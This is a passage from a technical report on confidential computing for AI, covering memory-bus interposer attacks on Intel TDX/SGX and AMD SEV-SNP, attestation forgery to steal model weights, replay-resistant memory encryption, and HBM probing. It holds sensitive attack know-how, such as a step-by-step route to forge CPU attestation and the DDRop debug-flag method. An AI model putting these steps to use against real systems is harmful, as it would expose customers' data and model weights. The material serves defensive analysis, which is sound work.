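| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer; altered operating system | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
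| DDRop (2026) | Active, dropping writes | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | Brief visit; host software | Plaintext of a TDX virtual machine; forged TDX attestation |

### Passive attacks

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes Membuster, the earliest of the six attacks, which was presented at a conference in 2020. Membuster recorded only the addresses, not the data, because ordinary memory modules have to receive addresses unencrypted. When a program looks up a word or a record, the addresses it accesses depend on what it is looking for, so their sequence can reveal the content. The researchers tested the attack on the spell checker Hunspell and the in-memory data store Memcached. A single uninterrupted run of the victim program leaked most of the sensitive data.

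The main obstacle was the CPU's cache, a small store of recently used data inside the chip, because requests for data already in the cache do not appear on the bus. Lee, Jung and colleagues reduced the cache space available for the addresses of interest, which forced more requests onto the bus. The victim program could not detect this interference. They then matched the noisy recording of the bus against the patterns that known words and records would produce.

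The paper also shows why attackers don't record all the traffic. On the DDR4 memory it considered, addresses alone came to 4.47 gibibytes per second, enough to fill an analyser's 64 gibibytes of storage in about 14 seconds. The data wires carry four times as much. One commercial device could stream compressed recordings to a large drive for over an hour, but the attacker would still have to know which moments matter.

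WireTap and TEE.fail, both from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, examine the encrypted data instead. Intel (2025) describes WireTap as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext for data with few possible values, which is the toy example above on a larger scale. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the method to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000.

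Chuang and colleagues contrast this with the $170,000 cited in earlier work, which they call vastly overestimated. The contrast is a little unfair, since $170,000 was the purchase price of the most expensive of three analysers that Lee, Jung and colleagues listed. The other two rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so a well-organised attacker in 2019 could have spent under $10,000. On RAND's scale, the required budget therefore fell from that of an opportunistic professional (OC2) to that of an amateur (OC1). However, cheaper equipment does not give amateurs access to the hardware, which they lack under RAND's definition.

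TEE.fail's main target was the Provisioning Certification Key, which each Intel server uses to certify its attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX depend on one Intel-signed enclave that holds this key. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for either technology, which gives 16 DDR5 channels. The researchers' equipment could observe only one channel, so the researchers altered the operating system to place the relevant data there. They also forced the data out of the cache and controlled the timing of the enclave's work.

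They then needed to watch only one signature. The signing method, ECDSA, multiplies a public point on a curve by a new secret number k for each signature, and the software processes k in small groups of bits with the help of a table. Each signature consists of two published numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key, h is a fingerprint of the message and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n and calculate the private key. The server in the experiment had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched machine.

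The result on AMD was narrower, because the extracted keys belonged to the customer's software and were not AMD's attestation keys. Recent AMD server CPUs offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. It does not cover the bus, so Chuang and colleagues could still extract signing keys from a constant-time program in the OpenSSL cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. Sakurai names SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where a bus attack can reach it.

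AMD's attestation keys have also been vulnerable to an attack that uses only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack, which extracted the secret from which Milan, an older generation of AMD server CPUs, derives these keys.

### An AI workload with a borrowed GPU report

A stolen Intel key matters for AI because customers rely on the CPU's attestation before they trust the GPU. With such a key, an attacker can proceed like this:

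1. The attacker takes the Provisioning Certification Key from one genuine, fully patched Intel server.
2. The attacker sets up the customer's workload without any TEE and uses the key to produce a report describing a TDX machine with the approved software.
3. When the customer also asks for a GPU report, the attacker supplies one from a genuine Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, located in a different computer.
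4. The customer finds that both reports have valid signatures and sends the data, or the key that unlocks the weights.
5. The workload runs in the open, where the attacker can read everything.

Step 3 works because a GPU report does not show which CPU the GPU is serving. Normally the software in the confidential virtual machine links the GPU to the CPU, and the customer uses the CPU's report to verify that this software is the approved version. Once the attacker can forge the CPU's report, the customer can no longer verify this.

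Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the substitution on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Two applications built on dstack, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

The stolen key can come from a server outside the data centre that the customer thinks they are using. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and impersonate a protected machine elsewhere, provided they can get the customer's workload sent to them. This is easy in networks that accept any computer with a valid report. In a large commercial cloud, the attacker would need help from someone inside the company or control over where the customer's traffic goes. Location proofs and lists of approved processors address this weakness by tying a report to particular machines.

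Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. But the customer cannot detect the theft from the reports, and Sakurai notes that revocation may take time.

### Redirected addresses

BadRAM and Battering RAM create aliases, pairs of addresses that lead to the same memory cell. The CPU guards one address, but an attacker who controls the other can access the same contents.

BadRAM works without an interposer. Every memory module reports its size when the server starts, and the BadRAM researchers altered one to report more memory than it had. The surplus addresses then became aliases for cells that were already in use. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. BadRAM broke the protections of SEV-SNP, but Intel had prepared for this kind of attack. According to *Rogue Memory*, a web page about BadRAM,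 trusted firmware in TDX and the server version of SGX checks for aliases at start-up. The same team later produced Battering RAM, and the team's university, KU Leuven, says that Intel and AMD have since released software fixes.

The Battering RAM interposer passes start-up checks by behaving normally until they are over. The attacker then switches on address redirection. On SGX, this gave the researchers plaintext access to all protected memory, because server SGX uses one key for all enclaves. An attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext and put it back at the same address after their own enclave has taken over that address. K1 and T have not changed, so the ciphertext decrypts correctly.

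SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so the same trick would produce only meaningless data. The researchers instead used Battering RAM to break SEV-SNP's attestation. The interposer worked only with DDR4, but SecurityWeek reported that the team expected a more advanced device to work on DDR5 because the underlying weakness remained.

### Writes that never arrive

The team's prediction came true in September 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026), from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, presented an active interposer for DDR5. DDR5 uses a different command format that makes redirection impractical, so DDRop drops selected writes instead. It exploits the memory's error handling so that the module discards a write command and the CPU never receives the error message. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the CPU later reads it as if it were current.

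The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting development and labour. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out that TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus to suit its second-hand equipment, a slowdown that somebody might notice. DDRop runs at full speed. Its designers say an attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest through software.

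On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues aimed DDRop at the page tables, which determine what memory each virtual machine can access. Intel's trusted firmware encrypts these tables to keep the operator from changing them. When the firmware creates a new table, it first writes empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps the data the attacker had left at that address, which decrypts to entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own virtual machine can then access any physical address in the server. The researchers report that this step works every time.

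They used that access in two ways, the first of which was to read a victim's memory. TDX has a debug mode that lets the host inspect a virtual machine, and a protected flag keeps it off in normal service. The attacker cannot write a chosen value to the flag, because the victim's data are encrypted with a different key. However, any ciphertext the attacker writes there decrypts to noise, which turns the flag on half the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success after n attempts is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or about 97 per cent after five. Once the flag is on, the attacker copies the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

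The other use was to forge attestation without stealing a key. When a virtual machine starts, TDX records a fingerprint of its initial state, called the launch measurement. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaces its measurement with that of a trusted one. This virtual machine belongs to the attacker, so its key is already the right one and the attacker doesn't have to guess. When a customer asks for proof, Intel's firmware signs a report that contains the false measurement.

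The outcome depends partly on TDX's integrity setting, which defaults to what Intel calls logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a check that would stop the attacker from tampering with a victim's data under a different key, and so would block the debug-mode attack. It does not block the forged measurement, which involves only the attacker's own key. In 2025 Intel recommended cryptographic integrity as additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The mode is still worth switching on, but it does not make attestation reliable against a physical attacker.

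### Whether these attacks break cloud AI

Headlines about these attacks often use the word "break". The attacks do break one specific promise, that the owner of a server cannot read what a customer does on it. They do not show that a stranger can now steal models from the cloud, or that anybody has read weights out of an accelerator by this route.

TEE.fail needed control of the operating system, which the cloud operator already has. A technician with a few minutes at a rack and no login would need an accomplice to handle the software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest other possibilities, including an interposer planted during shipping and access under legal compulsion, but these also require someone to control the host later.

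The recorder observes only one of 16 channels and has little capacity, which seriously limits an attacker who wants to copy bulk data. These limits matter much less for stealing a key, because an attacker who controls the operating system can choose what goes on that channel, and producing one signature takes only a moment.

None of the attacks, including TEE.fail, read HBM, but an attacker can obtain the weights without doing so. If the attacker forges an attestation, the customer sends the weights or their key to an unprotected machine, and the attacker never has to open a chip package. DDRop gives more direct access because debug mode exposes everything the victim keeps in private host memory. For an AI service, this can include prompts, keys and, during loading, the weights. DDRop's published case studies, however, concern virtual machines rather than AI services.

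Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts with a market value of $57 million. It protects its contracts with a single master key, which every validating computer keeps in an SGX enclave. The researchers extracted one node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without compromising Intel's attestation keys. An AI company that unlocks the same model on thousands of servers is in a similar position, because an attacker could steal the weights from its least secure site even if security is excellent at almost all the others.

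For most cloud customers, the practical danger comes from insiders at the provider and from governments that can compel or infiltrate it. These attacks matter little to customers who already trust the provider to guard its buildings and vet its staff, but they remove most of the benefit of confidential computing for customers who chose it to avoid relying on that trust.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' scope

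Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel says AES-XTS provides only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and does not protect integrity or prevent replay. The company says it stated this limit in a 2021 publication, and it declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a short notice from that October, and confirmed that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks.

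Chuang and colleagues accept that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but point out that many deployments use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. One example is BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, which handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep the people who run its machines honest. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected.

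The security writer Bruce Schneier sides with the researchers, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, disagreed in the comments, arguing that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of which code is running. He argued that full physical protection needs the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, the specialised devices that banks and others use to store keys.

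Stubbs is right about the engineering, and the vendors did publish their limits, but the exclusion is easy to miss. Nvidia lists interposers on DDR memory among the attacks that its confidential mode should withstand. Stopping them depends on the CPU's encryption, however, and the CPU vendors exclude these attacks. An AI customer who reads only the GPU documentation will expect a defence that the CPU vendors have not agreed to supply. The other benefit that Stubbs names is proof of which code is running, but TEE.fail and DDRop let an attacker forge that proof.

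The vendors' distinction between physical and software attackers also depends on their products resisting software attacks. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that reads protected memory and forges attestation reports without an interposer. It diverts the memory accesses of AMD's security processor to an attacker-controlled device, which leaves critical protections uninitialised. The attack comes from the host's software, which SEV-SNP is designed to defend against, so AMD cannot exclude it as a physical attack.

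Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs through a microcode update, so new software will not fix this weakness. The older SGX on desktop processors resisted this class of attack because its tweak changed with every write, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up this stronger method in server TEEs because they have to cover up to about a terabyte. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

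Intel has instead proposed a way to show who owns a machine. Its Platform Ownership Endorsements, which ship with its attestation software, are certificates in which an owner vouches for particular servers. They would let a customer reject a stolen key from an attacker's own server, but would not protect against an interposer inside a data centre whose owner has vouched for the server.

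## Memory encryption that also detects tampering and replay

DDRop succeeds because the CPU cannot tell an old value in host memory from the latest one. Chip designers have known a remedy for more than twenty years, and Intel once sold it in ordinary desktop processors. Servers lack it because it requires extra memory and extra traffic. Accelerators may be able to implement it with less overhead.

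### Three properties that fail separately

Memory protection can provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness, and a system can have any two without the third.

A server that stores plaintext but checks every block it reads against a trusted record of what it last wrote would detect any alteration or replay. An attacker with a passive interposer could still copy all the data, because copying doesn't change the blocks the server checks.

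Suppose instead that the server encrypts each block by XORing it with a secret pad, and uses a new pad for every write. Old ciphertext no longer helps the attacker, because the CPU would decrypt it with the wrong pad. However, flipping one bit of the current ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. DDRop's attackers had to rely on random noise to turn on TDX's debug flag, but with this encryption, an attacker who knew the flag's location could turn it on at the first attempt.

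An attacker can replay old data if the server encrypts each memory block and attaches a code proving that the CPU wrote this data at this address, but keeps no trusted record of when it was written. The attacker saves a block with its code, waits for the program to change the block, and then puts the old copies back. The old code is still valid, so the CPU might accept a permission that the program has since withdrawn.

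### Counters, authentication codes and a tree

The full remedy combines three mechanisms. The first is counter-based encryption, in which the CPU counts how often it has written each block. It encrypts the block's address A together with the count v, and uses the result as the pad:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(A ‖ v)

The symbol ‖ means the two numbers are joined end to end. Since v rises with every write, writing the same data to the same address produces different ciphertext each time, which defeats the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail built against AES-XTS. The CPU must never use the same pair of A and v twice under one key. If it did, an attacker could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and learn where the plaintexts differ. Intel's desktop engine used 56-bit counters, which would take about 228 years to run out at ten million writes a second to one block.

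The second mechanism is a message authentication code (MAC), a short fingerprint that only someone with the key K′ can calculate:

M = H_K′(C, A, v)

Including the ciphertext C in the authentication code exposes any altered bit, and including the address A exposes a moved block. Including the counter v ties the code to one particular write, but there are too many counters to keep on the chip. They have to be stored in the same untrusted memory as the data, where an attacker can replay old copies of the ciphertext, code and counter together.

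A hash tree (also called a Merkle tree or integrity tree) protects the counters. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the engine that Intel added to its processors for the original SGX, which was designed on the assumption that nothing outside the CPU package is trustworthy. Each 64-byte line in its tree holds eight counters and a 56-bit tag. The tag depends on those eight counters and on a counter in the parent line that goes up each time the child line changes. Parent lines have the same layout and are protected in the same way by the lines above them, until the remaining counters are few enough to stay on the chip.

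When the CPU writes a changed block back to memory, the engine does the following:

1. It fetches the block's counter and verifies it, as in a read.
2. It adds one to the counter, calculates the new pad and sends out the new ciphertext.
3. It calculates and stores a new MAC.
4. It adds one to the parent counter and recalculates the tag on the line below, then repeats this at each level up to the chip.

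A read goes like this:

1. The engine fetches the ciphertext, its MAC and the line that contains its counter.
2. As soon as it has the counter, it starts calculating the pad, often while the ciphertext is still on its way.
3. It checks the tag on the counter's line using the parent counter, then checks the parent's line in the same way. It stops at a counter on the chip, or at one that it has recently verified and still holds in a cache.
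4. It recalculates the MAC. If the result matches, it removes the pad and releases the plaintext.

If an attacker restores an old block with its authentication code, its counter and every tree line above it, the values in memory are all consistent with each other. The check on the topmost line still fails, because the on-chip counter has changed since the old values were copied.

### The cost at 512 megabytes and at one terabyte

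In a conference talk about the same engine, Gueron (2016) gave the storage needed to protect 96 megabytes of data. The MACs took 12 megabytes and the block counters another 12. The levels above the block counters took 1.5 megabytes, 192 kilobytes and 24 kilobytes, and the last 3 kilobytes of counters stayed on the chip.

The same layout works for any amount of memory. The figures below are for 64-byte blocks, with levels added until the remaining counters fit into 3 kilobytes. A terabyte here is 2⁴⁰ bytes.

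| | 512 MB protected | 1 TB protected |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 64 MB | 128 GB |
| Block counters | 64 MB | 128 GB |
| Tree levels above them, in memory | 4 levels, 9 MB | 8 levels, 18 GB |
| Counters on the chip | 2 KB | 1 KB |
| Total extra memory | 137 MB | 274 GB |
| Most 64-byte transfers for one read | 7 | 11 |

Extra storage is about 27 per cent of the protected data in both cases. The extra 137 megabytes hardly matters on a laptop that sets aside a small area for secrets, but a cloud company would have to install 1.27 terabytes in each server to rent out one terabyte. The tree's depth grows slowly, because each new level covers eight times as much memory. Even so, a read that finds nothing useful in the cache needs up to 11 transfers instead of one. Storing more counters on the chip would keep the tree at its smaller depth, but would take 4 megabytes of on-chip memory instead of 2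 kilobytes.

Caching reduces the effect of tree depth on running time. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, simulated a neural-network chip with this kind of tree and found that extending it from 128 megabytes to 8 gigabytes changed the running time by less than 0.2 per cent. Neural networks read memory in long runs, so the upper levels of the tree stay in the cache. CPU programs read memory less sequentially, so they benefit less from caching.

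### Why Intel's servers gave up freshness

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel removed the tree. SGX's designers had expected applications to keep a few secrets in an enclave, but cloud customers began to put whole applications inside. Programs that used a lot of enclave memory slowed down, mainly because fetching the tree took up bandwidth, and Johnson and colleagues considered the tree's storage a heavy burden at that scale. With the tree removed, the only delay left was a small one for encryption on each memory access.

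They acknowledge that the original SGX provided all three properties against physical attackers, while the server version keeps only confidentiality, and only against someone who sees the ciphertext once. Intel replaced part of the tree's protection against software attackers. A spare bit in the error-correcting memory marks which lines an enclave wrote, and trusted firmware checks for aliases at start-up, a check that Battering RAM later evaded.

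Johnson and colleagues combined encryption, tamper detection and replay detection on the link between two CPUs in the same server, with little overhead. Each end of the link is a trusted chip that can count messages, so each needs to store only one number. The same is true of encrypted PCIe. A memory module cannot authenticate the data it returns, so the CPU has to keep track of the state of every block it has written, possibly hours earlier.

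Intel has since restored part of the protection. Its optional cryptographic integrity mode stores a MAC in the error-correction bits beside each 64-byte line. The MAC is transferred with the data, so it adds no traffic, but it leaves fewer bits for correcting errors. Intel (2026) gives its length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another. At 28 bits, a random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts. The MAC covers the ciphertext, a value derived from the address, and a mark showing who owns the line, but no counter. An old line replayed with its old MAC therefore still passes the check, and Intel's own table lists "No" for replay protection against physical attacks in both modes.

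New firmware could not add the missing counters to these processors. Every memory access passes through a fixed encryption circuit that has no input for a counter, and firmware cannot intercept billions of accesses a second. Firmware could still protect a few critical structures. For example, trusted firmware could write a new page table, flush it from the cache and read it back from memory, which should reveal whether DDRop had dropped the write. This check would not stop an attacker from replaying the table later.

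Software inside a confidential virtual machine could maintain its own tree over its most sensitive data, but it would have a similar problem, because the root would also be in replayable memory unless the software could keep it on the chip. To defend against dictionary attacks only, Intel suggests that programs add fresh random values to sensitive data at every write, which takes more storage.

### Counters that an accelerator can calculate

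A CPU has to store a counter for each block because it cannot predict which blocks a program will write. An accelerator running a neural network can predict most of its writes. The weights do not change during inference, so one counter covers all of them. Each layer reads the previous layer's results and writes its own in an order fixed before the computation starts.

MGX, the design in the 2020 paper by Hua and colleagues, uses this regularity to calculate counters instead of storing them. The chip keeps a count of weight changes in one register and a count of inputs processed in another. The first count is the counter for the weights. The counter for a layer's results is the input count joined to the layer's number, so results from layer 7 for input 500 have the counter (500, 7). With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, a network of up to 256 layers could process 2⁵⁶ inputs before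 needing a new key.

Each write to an address must use a new counter, and each read must use the counter from the latest write to that address. If both conditions hold, the counters never leave the chip, so an attacker cannot replay them and the integrity tree is unnecessary. The MACs are the only metadata left in memory, and each can cover a large chunk because accelerators move data in large chunks. This also works for training, since each step updates every weight the same number of times.

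*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses similar counters in a chip designed to protect data without trusting the CPU. None of the chip's instructions can output private data in plaintext. The CPU supplies the counters for reading intermediate results, but this doesn't expose the data because a wrong counter only produces noise inside the accelerator. Encryption alone keeps data secret but lets an attacker corrupt the answers, so customers can choose to add integrity checks.

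*Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022), apparently an early version of the design later published as Securator, goes further by replacing the stored MACs with a running total for each layer. The chip XORs together the MACs of all the blocks it writes, does the same for the blocks it later reads, and compares the two totals. This removes almost all the extra traffic, but the chip detects tampering only after it has used the data.

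The shortcut uses exclusive or, which gives the same total in any order. *SeDA*, by Xuan, Wang and colleagues, points out that an attacker could therefore shuffle the blocks within a layer unless each code includes the block's position. Seculator's codes do include it. SeDA also chooses block sizes to suit the way neighbouring layers divide up the data, since a badly chosen size makes the chip check the same data repeatedly.

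### Simulated and measured overheads

The encryption-only version of GuardNN ran on real hardware, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure). All the other results come from simulations.

| Design | Protection | How tested | Slowdown in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, encryption only | Confidentiality | Built on an FPGA | Up to 3.1% |
| GuardNN, full | All three | Simulated | About 5% |
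| MGX | All three | Simulated | Under 1% |
| Securator (as Seculator) | All three | Simulated | Roughly 10%, by inference |
| SeDA | All three | Simulated | Under 1% |

The GuardNN paper gives the average slowdown from full protection as 1.05 per cent in one place, but its comparison table lists a running time of 1.05 times normal, which would be a 5 per cent slowdown. The Seculator figure is inferred from two results. The design ran 16 per cent faster than TNPU, an earlier design that was 22 per cent slower than an unprotected chip.

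Competing teams report much worse results for each other's designs. Shrivastava and Sarangi found GuardNN 44 per cent slower than an unprotected chip. Their simulation fetched a separate MAC for every 64 bytes, whereas Hua and colleagues used one per 512 bytes. Shrivastava and Sarangi consider the larger size impractical because successive layers often read data in different orders. In the SeDA simulations, MGX was 11 per cent slower with 64-byte blocks and 4 per cent slower with 512-byte blocks. A scheme like the original SGX was 22 per cent slower with 64-byte blocks. The exact rankings are therefore unreliable, but the teams agree that calculated counters and large blocks remove most of the slowdown.

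SeDA's other optimisation looks riskier. One run of AES produces a pad for only 16 bytes, so a fast memory needs many AES circuits. To reduce that number, SeDA runs AES once per block and derives further pads by combining the first with the cipher's internal round keys. In the simplest form of this scheme, the difference between the pads at any two positions is the same in every block. An attacker who knew the contents of one block could calculate that difference and learn how the data at those two positions differ from each other in every other block. Standard counter-based encryption does not have this weakness. A follow-up paper, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the approach and reports a 12.3 per cent speed-up over earlier designs, again in simulation.

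### Whether encrypting HBM must cost too much

Jain and colleagues write that Nvidia leaves HBM in plaintext because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. Encryption can add delay, circuitry and memory traffic, and these overheads differ greatly.

Delay is the least serious. An accelerator that calculates its own counters can start on the pad before the data arrive.

Encryption circuits take up chip area and use power. For GuardNN, Hua and colleagues estimated that a chip like Google's first TPU, with memory running at 34 gigabytes per second, would need 344 small AES circuits, adding 0.3 per cent to its area and 1.8 per cent to its power. A Blackwell GPU reads HBM at about 8 terabytes per second, some 235 times as fast. At that speed, the same design would need about 81,000 circuits, which would occupy roughly 250 square millimetres and draw 310 watts. These figures assume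 a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, and current processes fit far more circuitry into the same area and use less power per operation. The actual area and power should therefore be much lower, though still large enough to matter to a chip designer.

The amount of extra memory traffic depends on how much data each MAC covers. An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes adds 12.5 per cent, which could slow text generation by about 11 per cent because it spends so much of its time reading HBM. An 8-byte MAC for every kilobyte adds only 0.8 per cent and takes up about 1.4 gigabytes of storage in a B200.

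The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is fair if the GPU has to use a CPU's method, but much weaker if the method is designed around neural networks. But nobody in this line of research has tested such a method at HBM speed. The SeDA simulation of a server chip assumed a memory bandwidth of 20 gigabytes per second, 1/400 of Blackwell's.

GPUs also run arbitrary programs, whose writes are harder to predict than those of a TPU-like chip. A language-model service constantly allocates and frees memory for the stored state of different conversations, but the published tests cover mostly image classifiers and other fairly small networks. A GPU could still treat the weights as a read-only region with a single counter. That would protect the most valuable data, and another mechanism could handle memory with less predictable writes.

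### What encrypted memory still reveals

Memory encryption that also detects tampering and replay still leaves addresses visible on the bus, and the Membuster attack needed only those addresses. Lee and colleagues note that someone probing the bus can also see whether each request is a read or a write. The timing is visible as well.

Neural networks leak less through their memory access patterns than most programs do. An ordinary network makes the same accesses whatever its inputs and weight values, so the pattern reveals neither. However, an observer can infer the model's structure by seeing where one layer ends and how much data it uses. MGX and GuardNN treat this structure as public, which is reasonable for a model with a published design but less so for a company that regards its architecture as a trade secret.

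Networks that skip work depending on the input are harder to protect because their memory traffic varies with the input. With one such method, Hua and colleagues counted between 1.94 and 2.24 million memory accesses for different images in the same network. Mixture-of-experts language models should have a related problem, since they use only some of their weights for each piece of text. An observer who could see which weights the chip read would learn something about the text.

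As one defence, Shrivastava and Sarangi propose padding the layers with junk data to hide their true size, which slows processing in proportion to the padding. A more thorough method, oblivious RAM, moves data around after every access so that the access pattern looks random. Few systems use it because of the overhead, as Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *BOLT*. For a store of N records, hiding the pattern in the usual setting multiplies traffic by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log N, and practical stores that look up records by name can run more than 2,000 times slower than unprotected ones.

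BOLT reduces the overhead by keeping the accelerator's map of where everything is in HBM, on the assumption that nobody can observe memory sealed inside the package. The accelerator accesses the larger host memory in a randomised way. The traffic then grows with log log N, where N is the number of records. For a billion records, log₂ N is about 30 and log₂ log₂ N is about 5. Guo and colleagues' FPGA prototype answered queries up to 480 times faster than earlier systems. BOLT's security depends entirely on the package, so an attacker who can observe HBM could see the access patterns that the design is meant to hide.

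### Products with all three properties

Intel's original SGX shows that a mass-market processor can provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness together. *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors* describes SGX's engine as the first such protection in a widely deployed processor. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, Intel dropped the original SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors.

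The server hardware that most confidential AI services rely on lacks replay protection. Intel's server CPUs offer none against physical attackers, AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory without a counter to detect replay, and Nvidia does not list any encryption for Rubin's HBM. A cloud company may have built better protection into its own chips, but a customer would need documentation of the counters or an equivalent mechanism before relying on it.

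Research continues on both CPUs and accelerators. Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024), in *Toleo*, propose extending freshness to terabytes of memory using memory that can do some processing itself and CXL, a link for attaching extra memory. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) still builds on the counters and authentication codes used in MGX. Encryption, integrity and freshness are most likely to return together in accelerators that run only neural networks, because their designers can avoid the tree whose overhead made freshness impractical for servers.

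## Attacks on the chip package and data left in memory

Current accelerators probably hold model weights in HBM as plaintext, so the chip package is the main barrier against an attacker with laboratory tools. The attacker can try to open the package, or might get around it by disturbing the chip until a security check gives the wrong answer, using a test port that the manufacturer left active, or recovering data that remains in memory after the power goes off.

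### Non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive attacks

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) divides fault attacks by what the attacker does to the chip. The same division works for attacks that only read data. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed. The attacker might change the supply voltage or the clock, overheat the chip or aim an electromagnetic pulse at it. In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker at least partly opens the package and reaches the silicon with light, but does not touch the circuits. In an invasive attack, the attacker touches or alters the circuits, for example with microscopic needles.

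These categories describe how much an attack damages the chip, which roughly indicates what equipment the attacker needs and how likely the owner is to notice. They are a poor guide to how much the attack exposes. A brief change in voltage can reveal a processor's most important key, while weeks of invasive work may yield a few bits.

### Why HBM is hard to tap

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies (bare pieces of silicon) on top of a base die that handles communication. Vertical wires through the silicon connect them. The stack sits right beside the accelerator die, and both rest on a thin layer that carries the wires between them. Engineers also call this layer an interposer, but it is a permanent part of the package, unlike the devices that attackers plug into memory sockets. The layer sits on a substrate with solder balls that join the package to the board, and a cooler presses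 on the top of the package.

A DDR4 module has 64 data wires, not counting those for error correction. Its contacts are nearly a millimetre apart, and a person can pull it out of its socket by hand. A single HBM stack in an H100 has 1,024 data wires, with connections only tens of micrometres apart. The 80-gigabyte H100 uses five stacks, so it has 5,120 data wires, all inside the package. Gu and colleagues had this density in mind when they excluded such probing from their threat model.

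The chip also has to keep working while the attacker probes it. A probe adds electrical load to a wire designed to cross a very short gap, and this can corrupt the signal. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so it overheats quickly without its cooler, which covers the surface the attacker wants to reach.

A successful tap on one wire captures only about 0.02 per cent of the data. To steal the weights, an attacker needs thousands of taps, or has to move one tap thousands of times and make the accelerator read the same model after each move. On the host memory bus, an attacker can avoid this problem by stealing a 32-byte key instead. This is less likely to work with HBM, because the GPU's most sensitive keys appear to stay in its security processors.

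All this makes HBM probing difficult but not impossible. Chip makers open packages and probe live circuits to investigate faults, so the tools and skills exist. The survey *Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a method in which the attacker uses a focused ion beam to cut a hole down to a buried wire, then fills the hole with metal to bring the signal to a contact on the surface. According to Lee and colleagues, microprobing can reveal values in particular memory locations or on internal buses.

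No published work appears to show anyone reading data from the HBM of a working data-centre accelerator by probing it. The closest results come from other kinds of experiment. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, tested a real HBM2 chip and found that Rowhammer flips bits in it, at rates that differed by up to 79 per cent between channels. This confirms that HBM shares a known weakness of ordinary memory, but the experiment did not involve stealing data. Jain and colleagues report an "HBM dump attack", but they read the memory in software, through a modified driver, and their test card was an L40S, which Nvidia sells with GDDR6 rather than HBM.

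The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence of safety. Few university laboratories can afford to destroy data-centre accelerators, and researchers have little incentive to report an attack that vendors exclude from their threat models. An intelligence agency that succeeded would not publish the result. Thiergart and colleagues consider it a gap that vendors exclude physical attacks, and advise AI developers to approach accelerator makers during chip design, because protection inside the hardware takes years to develop.

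### Making a security check fail

An attacker who can run their own firmware on the GPU may not need to touch the HBM. Secure boot is supposed to prevent this by checking firmware signatures, but fault injection can defeat such checks.

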